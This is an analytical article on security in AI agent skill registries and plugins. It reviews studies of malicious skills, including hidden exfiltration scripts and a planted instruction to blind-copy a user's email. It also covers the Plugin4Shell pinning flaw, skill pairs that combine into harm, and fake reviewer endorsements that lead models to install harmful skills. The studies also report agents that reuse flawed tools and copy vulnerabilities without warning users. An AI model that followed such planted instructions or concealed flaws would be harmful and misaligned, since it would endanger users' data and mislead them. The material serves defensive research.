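Attackers on skill registries use companies' names to pass off malicious skills, much as typosquatters use misspelled package names. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills listed on the registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com in January 2026 and confirmed 157 as malicious. A single actor had made 85 of these (54.1%), each impersonating a different brand. The 85 skills shared 26 identical lines, including a promise that the user's credentials "are never transmitted", yet they downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server.

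Another malicious skill was a near-perfect copy of a legitimate one for making PowerPoint presentations. The attacker had added only three lines to a file of 484, instructing the assistant to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to an outside server. A supposed calculator gave the attacker remote control of the user's machine.

Some attacks needed no malicious code. One email skill's SKILL.md file contained a plain-English instruction to send the attacker a blind copy of messages without asking or telling the user. An assistant with access to email could carry this out using its ordinary tools. Liu, Chen and colleagues identified 632 harmful elements, of which 84.2% were in SKILL.md files and 8.5% in scripts. Attackers who poison a Python package usually have to write a working program, but someone who can write a convincing phishing email could probably write a malicious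 skill.

Users of generated code face this threat in a different form. They may still encounter malicious instructions on a web page or in an invoice, but a skill's instructions carry more authority because an assistant loads the skill in order to follow them.

### Why one count is so much higher than the other

In an earlier study of the same two registries, *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. They also found that 5.2% had severe patterns, which they describe as strongly suggesting malicious intent. That is about 1,600 skills, ten times as many as Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed in a collection three times the size.

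| | Liu, Wang and colleagues | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of collection | December 2025 | January 2026 |
| Skills | 31,132 | 98,380 |
| What counted | Malice, carelessness or a risky pattern | Harmful behaviour with signs of intent |
| Method | Rules and models read each skill | Rules and a model picked suspects, which researchers ran and reviewed |
| Result | 26.1% vulnerable, 5.2% with severe patterns | 0.16% malicious |

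The gap exists mainly because the studies counted different things. Liu, Wang and colleagues used "vulnerability" for anything from deliberate theft to an unpinned dependency, which is one without a fixed version. Unpinned dependencies were the most common problem in a smaller sample that they sorted by purpose. These can be serious, as the FutureSearch engineer found out, but they don't suggest that a skill's author intended harm.

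Even the 5.2% may include skills that aren't malicious, because the scanner rated the severity of patterns regardless of why an author had used them. For example, it rated downloading and running a script as severe, although legitimate installers often do this. It also flagged 67.4% of security-testing tools, and the researchers acknowledge that many of these may be legitimate but dangerous by design.

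Liu, Chen and colleagues used a similar scan only to find skills to investigate, and it flagged 4,287. They ran each skill in an isolated container with fake passwords and recorded what it did. In these tests, 762 skills did something suspicious, such as contacting an address that their documentation didn't mention. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 by hand and agreed that 157 were malicious. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as password managers.

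The count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and some malware waits longer than that to act. The researchers checked 413 of the suspects they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. If that rate holds for all 4,130 unconfirmed suspects, there were about 78 more malicious skills, and the share of all skills that are malicious rises from 0.16% to 0.24%.

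A further 93.2% of that sample contained what the researchers call dormant triggers, which the test didn't activate. If all of these were attacks, the rate would be above 4%, close to the 5.2% in the other study. This seems unlikely, since most of the suspect skills that did act suspiciously turned out to be harmless, but the paper doesn't rule it out. The researchers also didn't run the 94,093 skills that the first scan had cleared.

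Liu, Chen and colleagues reported all 157 skills to the registries, which removed 147 of them (93.6%) within 30 days. These removals give the lower count some outside support. But the registries mostly list skills stored on GitHub, so removing a listing doesn't delete copies that people have already installed.

Both studies are almost a year old, and the registries they describe were changing quickly. The number of skills that researchers could collect from skillsmp.com rose from 15,082 to 73,193 between December and January. One actor's 85 skills also made up much of the malicious share, which would have been 0.07% without them.

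### How often would an alarm be right?

So few skills are malicious that even a fairly accurate scanner for them will raise mostly false alarms. The following illustration uses the accuracy that Liu, Wang and colleagues measured for their scanner, which caught 82.5% of vulnerable skills (its *recall*). Of the skills it flagged, 86.7% were vulnerable (its *precision*).

We also need the false-alarm rate f, the share of sound skills that the scanner flags by mistake. If 26.1% of skills are vulnerable and 73.9% are not, the precision is

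0.867 = (0.825 × 0.261) / (0.825 × 0.261 + f × 0.739)

which gives an f of about 0.045, or 4.5%. Now suppose a scanner with the same recall and false-alarm rate looks for malicious skills among 100,000, of which 160 (0.16%) are malicious.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 132 | 28 | 160 |
| Not malicious | 4,493 | 95,347 | 99,840 |
| Total | 4,625 | 95,375 | 100,000 |

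Only 132 of the 4,625 alarms are true, or about 3%. In the 200 skills that Liu, Wang and colleagues checked by hand, the scanner wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 sound ones, or 5.8%. At that rate, the share of true alarms would drop to about 2%.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of their scanner's performance, because the scanner looked for vulnerabilities in general. It would correctly flag careless skills as well as malicious ones. If it flags about 26% of all skills and 0.16% are malicious, at most about 0.6% of the skills it flags can be malicious. The first scan by Liu, Chen and colleagues, which looked for signs of known attacks, came closer to the illustration. They confirmed 157 of its 4,287 suspects (3.7%) as malicious.

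A scanner can be useful even if only 3% of the skills it flags are malicious. A flagged skill is still about 18 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random, and reviewers who examined only the flagged skills would find 132 of the 160 malicious ones after checking less than 5% of the total. The scanner would work poorly as an automatic filter, because it would reject 34 harmless skills for each malicious one. Users who saw its warnings directly would soon learn that nearly all of them were wrong.

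### Few malicious components, many installations

Neither study measured how likely a user is to install a malicious skill, which depends on how often people and assistants choose each one. A registry could have thousands of malicious skills that nobody installs, or a single one that is extremely popular. The skill on skills.sh with 1.7 million installations in July 2026 may have reached more people than all 157 in the January study, even if many of those installations were repeats.

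In March, attackers added two malicious versions to a PyPI package that had been safe until then. Because this affected only one package, the share of malicious packages on PyPI barely changed, despite 119,000 downloads.

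## What does it mean that a library has been audited?

Suppose an expert had examined every line of LiteLLM on 23 March 2026, the day before the first attack on it, and correctly reported that the package was clean. A developer who read the report and installed the newest version the next day could still have received malware, because the report covered an earlier version.

A clean audit means that a reviewer examined one version of a component by itself on a certain date, looked for certain threats, assumed a certain use, and found nothing. A developer choosing a library for a project can read the report and check whether those conditions hold. An assistant that picks functions at run time usually relies on their descriptions, which may not mention an audit. It may also pass a function any file and combine it with any other function.

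These limits weaken the case for reuse, but they don't make generated code safer, since most of it has never been audited.

### The list of threats

An auditor mostly finds the kinds of problem the audit was designed to find. For example, the tool that uploaded "local" PDFs to an outside service could pass a malware scan, because legitimate programs often upload files. The scan would do little to protect someone who used the tool on a confidential contract.

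Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, show how much an audit's result depends on its list of checks. They screened 1,520 skills from ClawHub for eight capabilities, such as starting other programs, and flagged any skill that had one of ten risky combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network. The screen flagged 869 skills (57.2%) and passed 651. Two earlier scans, which used different lists and samples, flagged 26.1% and 36%.

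The researchers call the 651 skills "individually safe" but add that this means only that they have none of the ten combinations. Such a skill could still contain a serious bug or a false description. If a registry reduced the result to a "safe" badge, users and assistants would no longer see that qualification.

### The version that was checked

Security engineers use the phrase *time of check to time of use* for the gap between checking something and using it, during which it can change. The gap is short when a user approves a generated script just before it runs, but it can last for months when a component is reused.

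In June 2026, the security company Air Security (AIR) spread a test skill that changed its behaviour after passing review, as Constantin (2026) reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. Components can also change owners. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* mentions takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, which affected 134,000 agents by the company's count. An audit done before the takeovers would have covered the former owners' work.

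Remote tools are the hardest to audit. Red Hat (2026) points out that an operator can change what an MCP server returns without a commit (a recorded change to the code), a review or an automated test. A plugin can pin the server's address, but this only controls where the assistant sends its requests.

For code that runs on the user's own machine, pinning to a commit hash should close the gap. A commit hash is a 40-character fingerprint that Git, the most widely used system for tracking versions of code, computes from a snapshot of a project. Different code gives a different hash. If a marketplace records the hash of the snapshot a reviewer approved, an assistant can confirm that it has installed exactly that code, but it has to compare the hashes to do so.

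### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell in how four leading coding assistants installed plugins (add-ons that can contain skills and connections to tools). Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI each requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't verify that the code they received matched it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the assistant would still report that it had installed the approved version.

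This could happen without a mistake by the reviewer or the marketplace. The attacker had to control the repository, but pinning is meant to guard against attackers who do, such as a dishonest author, a new owner or a thief with the maintainer's password. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that GitHub's documentation described a pinned installation as immune to two common ways of changing what a repository delivers. According to Trent's *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026), Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an installed plugin could change without the user doing anything.

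The fix is for the assistant to compare the fetched code with the pinned hash and stop if they differ, which takes one line of code according to Constantin (2026) in *Plugin4Shell*. AIR told all four companies about the flaw in June.

| Assistant | Fixed version | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released it on 16 June and confirmed the fix to AIR the next day |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | Listed the fix in its public record of changes; AIR verified it on 12 August |
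| GitHub Copilot | None found by 27 September | Announced no fix |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Confirmed on 4 August that it was retiring the product |

The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list nine changes, and Digital Matters found no mention of this fix among them, so users who rely on the notes to decide when to update had no reason to hurry.

AIR sells its own marketplace, which it says was not affected, so it benefits if people distrust the others. Its claim that millions of agents were vulnerable refers to everyone who used the four products, but a single attacker could have reached only the users of plugins whose repositories they controlled. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, although the LiteLLM malware had reached a developer through an MCP server in Cursor six months earlier. Still, the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI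 confirm that the flaw was real.

### The use the auditor expected

An auditor also has to assume something about how people will use a component. Suppose a program saves its settings in pickle, a standard Python format, and loads them again with this function:

```python
import pickle

def load_saved_file(path):
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return pickle.load(f)
```

A pickle file can contain instructions that run when Python loads it, so Python's documentation warns against loading one from an untrusted source. This program loads only files it saved itself, so an auditor can reasonably approve the function. The description, "Loads a saved file and returns its contents", is also accurate.

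Months later, a customer emails the user a file in the same format, and the user asks the assistant what is in it. The assistant finds `load_saved_file` and calls it. The function hasn't changed since the audit and works as described, but opening the file could give an attacker control of the user's machine if the customer is dishonest or if someone else sent the file from the customer's account.

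In an ordinary program, a developer decides once where a function gets its files, and an auditor can see that decision in the calling code. An assistant makes the decision again for each request, so an auditor has no calling code to read in advance. Attackers can also choose the request. *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on an attack called SkillAttack, which used hostile requests to exploit well-intended skills without modifying them.

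Generated code may be safer here, because a model that writes a new script for the customer's file can take into account that the file came from outside and choose a safer way to read it. But more than half of the agents' attempts in CASE-Bench worked normally and failed against an attack, so there is little reason to rely on this. A simpler precaution is for the auditor to put the assumption in the description, where the assistant will see it, for example "Only for files this program saved".

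### Two safe functions can make an unsafe pair

Suppose a library contains `read_notes`, which returns the user's private notes, and `send_message`, which sends a text to any address. An auditor finds that `read_notes` can't change anything or contact anyone. `send_message` can contact anyone, but it has no access to private data and sends only the text the caller supplies. Both functions pass the audit, but an assistant that has both can send the user's private notes to a stranger.

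This could happen without an attacker. A contractor writes to ask about a building project, the user tells the assistant to reply with any useful background, and the assistant includes a note about how much the user is willing to pay. Or the contractor's email could contain a prompt injection designed to extract the notes. In either case, both functions work exactly as described.

Wang and colleagues express the problem with sets. Let Cap(f) be the capabilities of function f, and let P be a combination that a security policy forbids, here reading private data and sending data out. Then

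P ⊄ Cap(`read_notes`) and P ⊄ Cap(`send_message`), but P ⊆ Cap(`read_notes`) ∪ Cap(`send_message`)

Each function satisfies the policy on its own, but the two together violate the same policy. This idea is older than AI assistants. The paper cites a result by McCullough about *non-interference*, the property that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders can observe. Two systems can each have this property but lose it when connected.

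A combination of steps is easier to review in generated code than in a series of function calls. If a model writes one script that reads the notes and sends a message, a reader can follow the notes from one step to the other in the same file. When an assistant calls two stored functions instead, the notes pass between them through the model's context, so someone who audited the code of both functions would not see the connection.

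### How many combinations are there?

A library of n functions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three, so a library of 100 functions has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If an auditor needs ten minutes for each item, checking the individual functions takes about 17 hours. Checking the pairs takes 825 hours, or about five months of full-time work, and checking the triples takes more than 13 years. A 101st function would add 100 more pairs and 4,950 more triples.

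Order can matter too, since reading notes before sending a message is different from reading them afterwards. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every ordered sequence of distinct capabilities. A skill with three capabilities allows 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 sequences. Two such skills with no capabilities in common have six between them, which allow 1,956 sequences. Only 30 of these use one skill alone, so an auditor who checks the skills separately leaves 1,926 unexamined, though most of those are presumably harmless.

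### How many pairs are dangerous?

Wang and colleagues pooled the capabilities of each possible pair of the 651 skills that had passed their screen. Of the 211,575 pairs, 47,075 (22.25%) had one of the ten forbidden combinations.

That figure is far too high as an estimate of danger. The program looked for patterns in both code and text, so it could count a capability that a skill's instructions only mentioned. Some pairs also matched several combinations, which made 78,878 matches in all. The researchers sampled 200 matches, 20 for each combination. Two models assessed them, and then a person decided every case. After weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3–27.4%). For the most common combination, reading files and sending data, only 2 of the 20 sampled matches were real risks.

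If the same share applies to pairs, about 4% of all pairs, or 8,600, are risky, even though each skill had passed the screen. This figure is rough because it assumes that when a pair matches several combinations, those combinations are either all real or all false.

A pair of skills that could do harm may never do any. Zhou and colleagues tested this by running pairs in a sandbox and checking whether harm occurred, rather than relying on the model's text output. They started with 4,000 public skills and eight kinds of harm, such as stealing credentials and destroying files. For each kind, they searched for 70 pairs whose combined capabilities matched what the harm required. Three security scanners that checked the skills one at a time each passed about 98% of them.

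| How the researchers chose the pairs | Harm with unmodified skills | Harm after editing both skills |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for complementary capabilities | 17.0% | 52.3% |
| Chose skills related to the harm by subject | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| Chose skills at random | 3.1% | 4.5% |

The prompts in these tests described only a harmless task. The 17.0% is the success rate for an attacker who looks for suitable pairs and gets a user to install both. The 3.1% is closer to what an ordinary user risks, although people don't install skills at random. That figure is based on only 17 of 560 pairs, and the researchers tested each pair for just one kind of harm.

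In a library of 100 similar skills, 3.1% of the pairs would be about 150 pairs, and the 4% from Wang and colleagues would be about 200. The two estimates may be close by coincidence, since one is based on harm in a sandbox and the other on risky capabilities.

The 52.3% figure should be treated with more caution. To get it, the researchers rewrote parts of the skills' instructions to make the two work together better, typically adding about 40 tokens, and discarded any version that the scanner SkillSafe rejected. Yet the share of skills that SkillSafe passed fell from 98.2% to 93.8%, which shouldn't happen if the researchers kept only approved edits. The paper also describes success with harmless prompts as low, which is hard to reconcile with a rate above 50%. The other two scanners passed 92% and 97% of the skills after editing, so the edits would often have got through a registry that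 checks each skill separately.

### Does the model make the connection?

Whether two safe skills cause harm together depends heavily on the model that uses them. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) paired a skill that could only find things with one that could change things, in 150 cases involving access permissions, network settings and similar matters. A trial counted as harmful only if the assistant used the second skill on what the first had found. The prompts described a legitimate task and didn't tell the assistant to connect the skills in a harmful way.

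The skill that found things never caused harm by itself, and the skill that changed things caused harm in 1.4% of trials. With both skills, the average rate of harm across nine models was 33.6%. The experiment's design partly explains the difference, because a skill that can only read has almost no way to cause a change. The variation between models is more informative. With both skills, the rate was 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 48.1% for GPT-5.5, 4.4% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm slightly less often with both skills than with only the skill that changed things.

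An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that installing a dangerous pair of skills does not make a model more likely to carry out a dangerous request. They gave six models the same direct request to download and run a program, and varied only which skills were installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with a pair that had the necessary capabilities.

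The two experiments are compatible. In the first, one skill supplied a target that the assistant would not otherwise have had. In the second, the user's request already contained everything the model needed, so the skills added nothing. Similarly, a model that can write and run any command can read the user's notes and send a message without either stored function, so removing `send_message` from the library would protect the user very little. Combinations of functions matter most when an assistant can do only what its functions allow, because the auditor's approval is then supposed to limit what the assistant can do.

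These models are no longer the newest, and all three papers used artificial environments. Registries and companies may also have runtime restrictions that the experiments left out.

### When an assistant hears that something has been reviewed

An audit can also do harm if an assistant applies the result to something the auditor never examined. Xie and colleagues offered five models a harmful skill to install, 401 times each. Without an endorsement, the models installed it in 1.1% of trials on average. When another skill that presented itself as a security reviewer had first endorsed it, the average rose to 83.9%.

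| Model | Installed without an endorsement | Installed after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.5% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 never connected the two skills harmfully in the earlier test but accepted every endorsed installation in this one, so a model that resists one kind of combination may still accept another. The effect is also much stronger than in SkillSec-Eval, where skills with invented badges and ratings were chosen in 46% of selections. The settings differ too much for a close comparison, but an endorsement from a separate "reviewer" may seem more independent than praise in a skill's own description.

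Users might want an assistant to act on a real security review, but these assistants accepted a favourable assessment without checking who had made it or what it covered. A genuine audit of version 1.2 could similarly mislead an assistant that was about to install version 1.3.

In a further test, ten models decided whether to approve risky requests in areas such as finance, personnel and privacy. They approved 15.7% when the preceding text was unrelated, and 34.0% when another skill had first given a non-binding opinion that resembled approval. An ordinary description of the task, with no opinion from another skill, already raised approvals to 27.0%, so much of the increase did not come from combining skills. GPT-5.4 approved slightly fewer requests after the opinion than without it, whereas Kimi-K2's approvals rose from 47.3% to 88.4%.

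### What a good audit record looks like

Auditing components one at a time is still useful because it makes attacks that use a single malicious skill harder. Such a skill is easier to build than a harmful pair, because the attacker doesn't have to get both parts onto the same machine and hope that the model connects them. In early 2026, ClawHub let almost anyone publish a skill. According to Zhou and colleagues, it now combines a malware scan by VirusTotal, an automated analysis of the code, and SkillSpector, a tool that uses both fixed rules and an analysis of meaning. These programs can cover a whole registry, but they raise false alarms and miss some attacks.

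People can examine a small library much more closely. OpenZeppelin Contracts is a library for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. Its public repository lists the date, version, exact commit, auditor and scope of each audit. An outside firm, LevelK, audited version 2.0 in 2018. For version 5.0 in 2023, OpenZeppelin's own auditors examined the changes since the previous version. Users of version 5.0 therefore depend on the company to judge its own work, but they can look up what its auditors examined and compare the commit with the code they installed. OpenZeppelin also warns developers against installing the development branch, because it lacks the security measures that the company applies to releases.

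Assistants can use this library through OpenZeppelin's MCP server. The assistant chooses options such as the type of token and who may create more of it, and receives a contract built from the library's components. The model doesn't have to write the most sensitive code itself. But the library's audits don't cover whatever the user or the assistant adds to the contract afterward.

Audits also didn't prevent a vulnerability that arose from combining two of the library's components. ERC2771Context lets someone else submit a transaction on a user's behalf, and Multicall bundles several calls into one. In December 2023, developers learned that an attacker could pose as another user in a contract with both features. OpenZeppelin released new versions in which the two components work together safely, so any developer or assistant that installed the updated library got the fix. But the fix came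 too late for many contracts already on a blockchain, because they can't be changed.

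## What goes wrong when an assistant builds its own library?

Usually, no outsider audits a library that an assistant builds for itself. The assistant writes a function and saves it if it works on the current task. That function can still lack a check that the task didn't need. The omission does no harm until the assistant reuses the function for a task where the check matters.

### A tool for unpacking archives

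Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give a simple example. A user wants to extract the contents of a tar file, a common type of archive, to a folder. The assistant writes a tool called `extract_tar_contents`, which in essence does this:

```python
import tarfile

def extract_tar_contents(tar_path, target_folder):
    with tarfile.open(tar_path) as archive:
        archive.extractall(target_folder)
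```

An archive stores a path with each file, and `extractall` appends that path to the target folder's path to decide where to write the file. In a path, `..` means "go up one level", so a file stored as `../etc/passwd` ends up outside the target folder. With enough `..` steps, an attacker can overwrite a system file or plant a script that runs when the user logs in.

The user's first archive contains no path that lets an attacker choose where a file is written, so the assistant's extraction tool works and the assistant saves it. Later the user asks the assistant to extract `myfile.tar`, which does contain such a path. The assistant finds the tool by its description and calls it, and the tool writes a file where the attacker wanted it.

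The tool's record of success doesn't show whether it has the check. Suppose 40% of newly written extraction tools lack it. Tools with and without the check work equally well on harmless archives, so after 50 successful uses on such archives, a given tool still has a 40% chance of lacking it. A developer who saw those successes might reasonably, but wrongly, feel safer.

If the assistant wrote new code for each archive, the model would have another chance to include the check, and the request might reveal that the archive came from a stranger. But the model could also omit the check, as models often did in CASE-Bench. One clear advantage of reuse is that upgrading to Python 3.14 makes a saved tool that calls `extractall` safe, because that version, released in October 2025, rejects such paths by default. Upgrading would not fix extraction code that a model wrote from scratch.

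### The misevolution study

Shao and colleagues call it *misevolution* when an agent's attempts to improve itself cause harm that nobody intended. Their September 2025 study covered agents that retrained their own models, saved memories, made tools or redesigned their workflows. The tool experiments are the most relevant to accumulated libraries.

The researchers wrote 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different type of vulnerability. The agent followed the design of Alita, which saves its new tools as MCP servers. In each pair, the agent first received a harmless task, during which it could create a tool, and then a similar task with a security risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the record of the second task, judged whether the agent had acted safely and, if not, located the fault.

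| Model | Later tasks judged unsafe | Because the saved tool was flawed | Because the agent misused a sound tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
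| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

One flawed tool decided whether a web address belonged to a domain by checking whether the address ended with the domain's name, so it accepted `malicious_example.com` as part of `example.com`. A scanner or a careful reviewer could have found this mistake before the agent saved the tool.

Misuse of a sound tool is harder to prevent. In one of five extra cases the researchers wrote by hand, a user wanted a test folder to be identical to a development folder. The agent made a tool that copied files across and deleted anything that wasn't in the source. Later, the user asked it to update one database settings file on the live system, and the agent chose the same tool. By their analysis, this would have deleted every other settings file in the live folder. Scanning the tool's code would not have helped, because the code was right for its original purpose.

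The line between a flawed tool and a misused one isn't always clear. In another of the five cases, a user asked the agent to remove personal details from customer records, specifically the name and phone number columns. The agent wrote a tool that looked for a short list of such columns. When the agent later used the tool on medical records, it left in postal codes and ages, which together can identify a patient. The fault could lie in the tool's short list or in the agent's decision to use it on medical data. The archive tool is similar, since it is safe for archives that the user made.

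Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool before saving it and having a model check it again before each reuse, but they did not test either step. A perfect scan could prevent at most the 34.5% of cases with a flawed tool, so the check at reuse would have to handle the rest.

### How far to trust the 65.5%

The higher figure in the paper's introduction, over 76%, is the result for GPT-4o alone, the worst of the eight models, and it includes the cases in which the tool was sound. The introduction presents it as the share of cases in which agents built on leading models created and reused potentially vulnerable tools.

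With only 25 pairs, each pair accounts for four percentage points of a model's score. A score of 68% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so readers can't tell from the table which model is safest. The average is more reliable, but it still depends on the same 25 pairs.

A model also did the judging, based on the agent's steps and not on whether an attack succeeded. Human experts checked the verdicts for two of the models. Cohen's kappa for their agreement with the judge was 0.72 and 0.82, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, but some verdicts may still be wrong.

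The agent's instructions may have raised the rate. They included promises of a reward for creating helpful tools and a million dollars for solving the task correctly, but no request to consider security.

The study's biggest gap is that no agent solved the later tasks with newly generated code. If the same models would also have written unsafe code in 65% of those tasks from scratch, saving tools made no difference to the rate. The study is therefore good evidence that agents save and reuse tools without enough care, but it doesn't show whether reuse is more dangerous than generating new code.

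The study's memory experiment compared SE-Agent, a coding agent, before and after it saved summaries of strategies that had helped it solve ordinary programming problems. It refused 99.4% of requests to write malicious code before it had any saved strategies, but only 54.4% with them in its context. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. The strategies also increased its success rate on a sample of 50 programming problems from 46% to 60%. The experiment shows that material saved from harmless work can make an agent less likely to refuse a dangerous request. It doesn't prove that stored code has the same effect, since a saved strategy isn't a function.

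### Tools made from tampered projects

Agents can also fill a library with other people's code. Shao and colleagues gave agents 371 tampered versions of software from eight popular GitHub projects, each as one long text, and asked them to package it as a tool. A model had hidden malicious code in each version, disguised as ordinary features such as logging or error handling. The researchers counted how often the agents noticed a problem and refused.

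Qwen3-235B did best, refusing 27 of the 371 tampered projects (7.28%). GPT-4o refused one. On average, the six models failed to reject malicious tools 97% of the time. The paper's summary puts the failure rate at nearly 93%, but that is Qwen3-235B's result alone. The paper's other headline figure, 76%, overstates the average for reused tools.

These low refusal rates partly reflect the instructions, which told the agent to read mainly the project's readme file and to use the code only for reference. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse unsafe projects, the refusal rate rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could evidently recognise much of the malicious code but didn't check for it without that instruction. Qwen3-235B still accepted about 115 of the 371 projects. All the projects were malicious, so the test can't show how often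 the instruction would make an agent refuse a safe one.

### Newer models and safety reminders

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) reported similar tests of 11 newer models. The two studies share several authors and use the same judge for reused tools, so the follow-up is not an independent check. The agents reused a saved tool unsafely in 24–56% of the 25 pairs, averaging 43%. They accepted 82–95% of the 371 tampered projects.

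The fall from 65.5% to 43% may exaggerate the improvement. The follow-up counted a case only if the agent reused a saved tool and the outcome was unsafe, whereas the original also counted some failures attributed to other steps. The zero rate that the report gives for the period before the agents began to save tools isn't a baseline for generated code, because an agent with no saved tools cannot fail under this definition.

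The follow-up's most useful result came from reminding ten of the models to treat all tools and downloaded code as potentially unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe reuse of its own tools | With the reminder | Tampered projects accepted | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 40% | 86% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 16% | 95% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 20% | 84% | 21% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 52% | 88% | 87% |
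| Average of all ten | 43% | 35% | 89% | 55% |

With the reminder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected nearly all the tampered projects, but the reminder did not make it more careful with tools it had made itself. One possible reason is that a tool with a missing check looks normal, while malicious code looks suspicious to a model that searches for it. To detect the danger, the model has to compare the new task with the old one. Kimi K2's apparent decline with its own tools is only three cases.

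### How flaws spread into new code

An assistant that reads a flawed function as an example may repeat the flaw in new code, even if it never calls the function. Accumulated libraries make this more likely. Voyager, for example, shows its model the five closest stored programs whenever the model writes a new one.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) measured how strongly existing code affects what agents write. The study gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of other code in the project. It used existing software projects rather than libraries built by agents, but an agent reads both in much the same way.

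In 96 tasks, the agent had to write the server-side code for a web application. The project contained up to five finished applications that the new one didn't need. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each finished application, and also ran the tasks with no other applications present. They tested whether the agent's code worked and attacked it with known exploits.

The other 20 tasks came from five real projects in C and C++, languages in which a programming mistake can let an attacker corrupt a program's memory. The researchers removed a piece of code where the developers had once made such a mistake, and the agent had to write it again. Each task had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it wasn't. In one pair, the only relevant difference was whether the similar code checked that data would fit in the space set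 aside for it. GPT-5.6 Sol read that code and copied the check when there was one. Otherwise it wrote the code without a check, and the exploit worked.

| Tasks | Comparison | Average change in working, secure solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Web backends | Insecure examples instead of none | −3.4 points |
| Web backends | Secure examples instead of none | +4.4 points |
| Web backends | Insecure examples instead of secure ones | −7.8 points |
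| C and C++ | Insecure examples instead of secure ones | −35.4 points |

The 3.4% and 35.4% reported side by side in the abstract measure different things. The 3.4% comes from comparing insecure examples with no examples, which wasn't possible in the C and C++ projects because the agent needed the surrounding code. The backend result that corresponds to 35.4% is 7.8%. The remaining difference makes sense, since an agent that has to study existing code to do its task will probably imitate it more.

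All five recent models that attempted the C and C++ tasks produced fewer secure solutions when given insecure examples, with drops of 25 to 49 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped the most, from 91% to 42%. However, the researchers chose tasks where the project contained a close match for the missing code, and they edited that match to create the two versions. A typical programming task may have no such match. In the backend tasks, types of flaw that couldn't occur in the new application had little effect, so agents don't seem to become careless in general after reading bad code.

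Secure examples helped for the same reason that insecure ones did harm. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure backends was nine points higher when it could see secure applications than when it worked alone. Similarly, in CASE-Bench, GPT-5.4 wrote a safe image reader after seeing the necessary check in another reader. A well-checked library can therefore improve even the code that an assistant generates.

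Instructions changed how much the agents copied, but didn't make them copy selectively. Telling them to follow the project's style increased both the benefit of secure backend examples and the harm from insecure ones. Warning them not to copy bugs from existing code weakened both effects. A general reminder about security worked better overall, but insecure examples still did harm. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol's C and C++ code was secure in every run with secure examples, but in only 68% of runs with insecure ones.

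The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these mistakes. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code for bugs, they identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Asked separately why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar flawed code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of answers. Models don't always explain their own reasons accurately, but these answers agree with the experiment. The agents rarely warned users about the flaw. Three of the five never mentioned it in their closing message, and Claude Opus 5.5, which mentioned it most often, did so in 11.8% of cases.

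It would therefore make sense to have an assistant review each function before saving it. The 69.9% may overstate how well this would work, because the researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable. They didn't measure how often the assistant reports bugs in sound code, and such false alarms would make it less useful as a reviewer.

Sun and colleagues worry that copied flaws will become examples for further copies, making a project's security steadily worse. They tested only one step of this process. Whether the decline continues depends on how quickly people and agents fix old flaws compared with how quickly agents copy them.

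### Do dangerous tools survive because they are useful?

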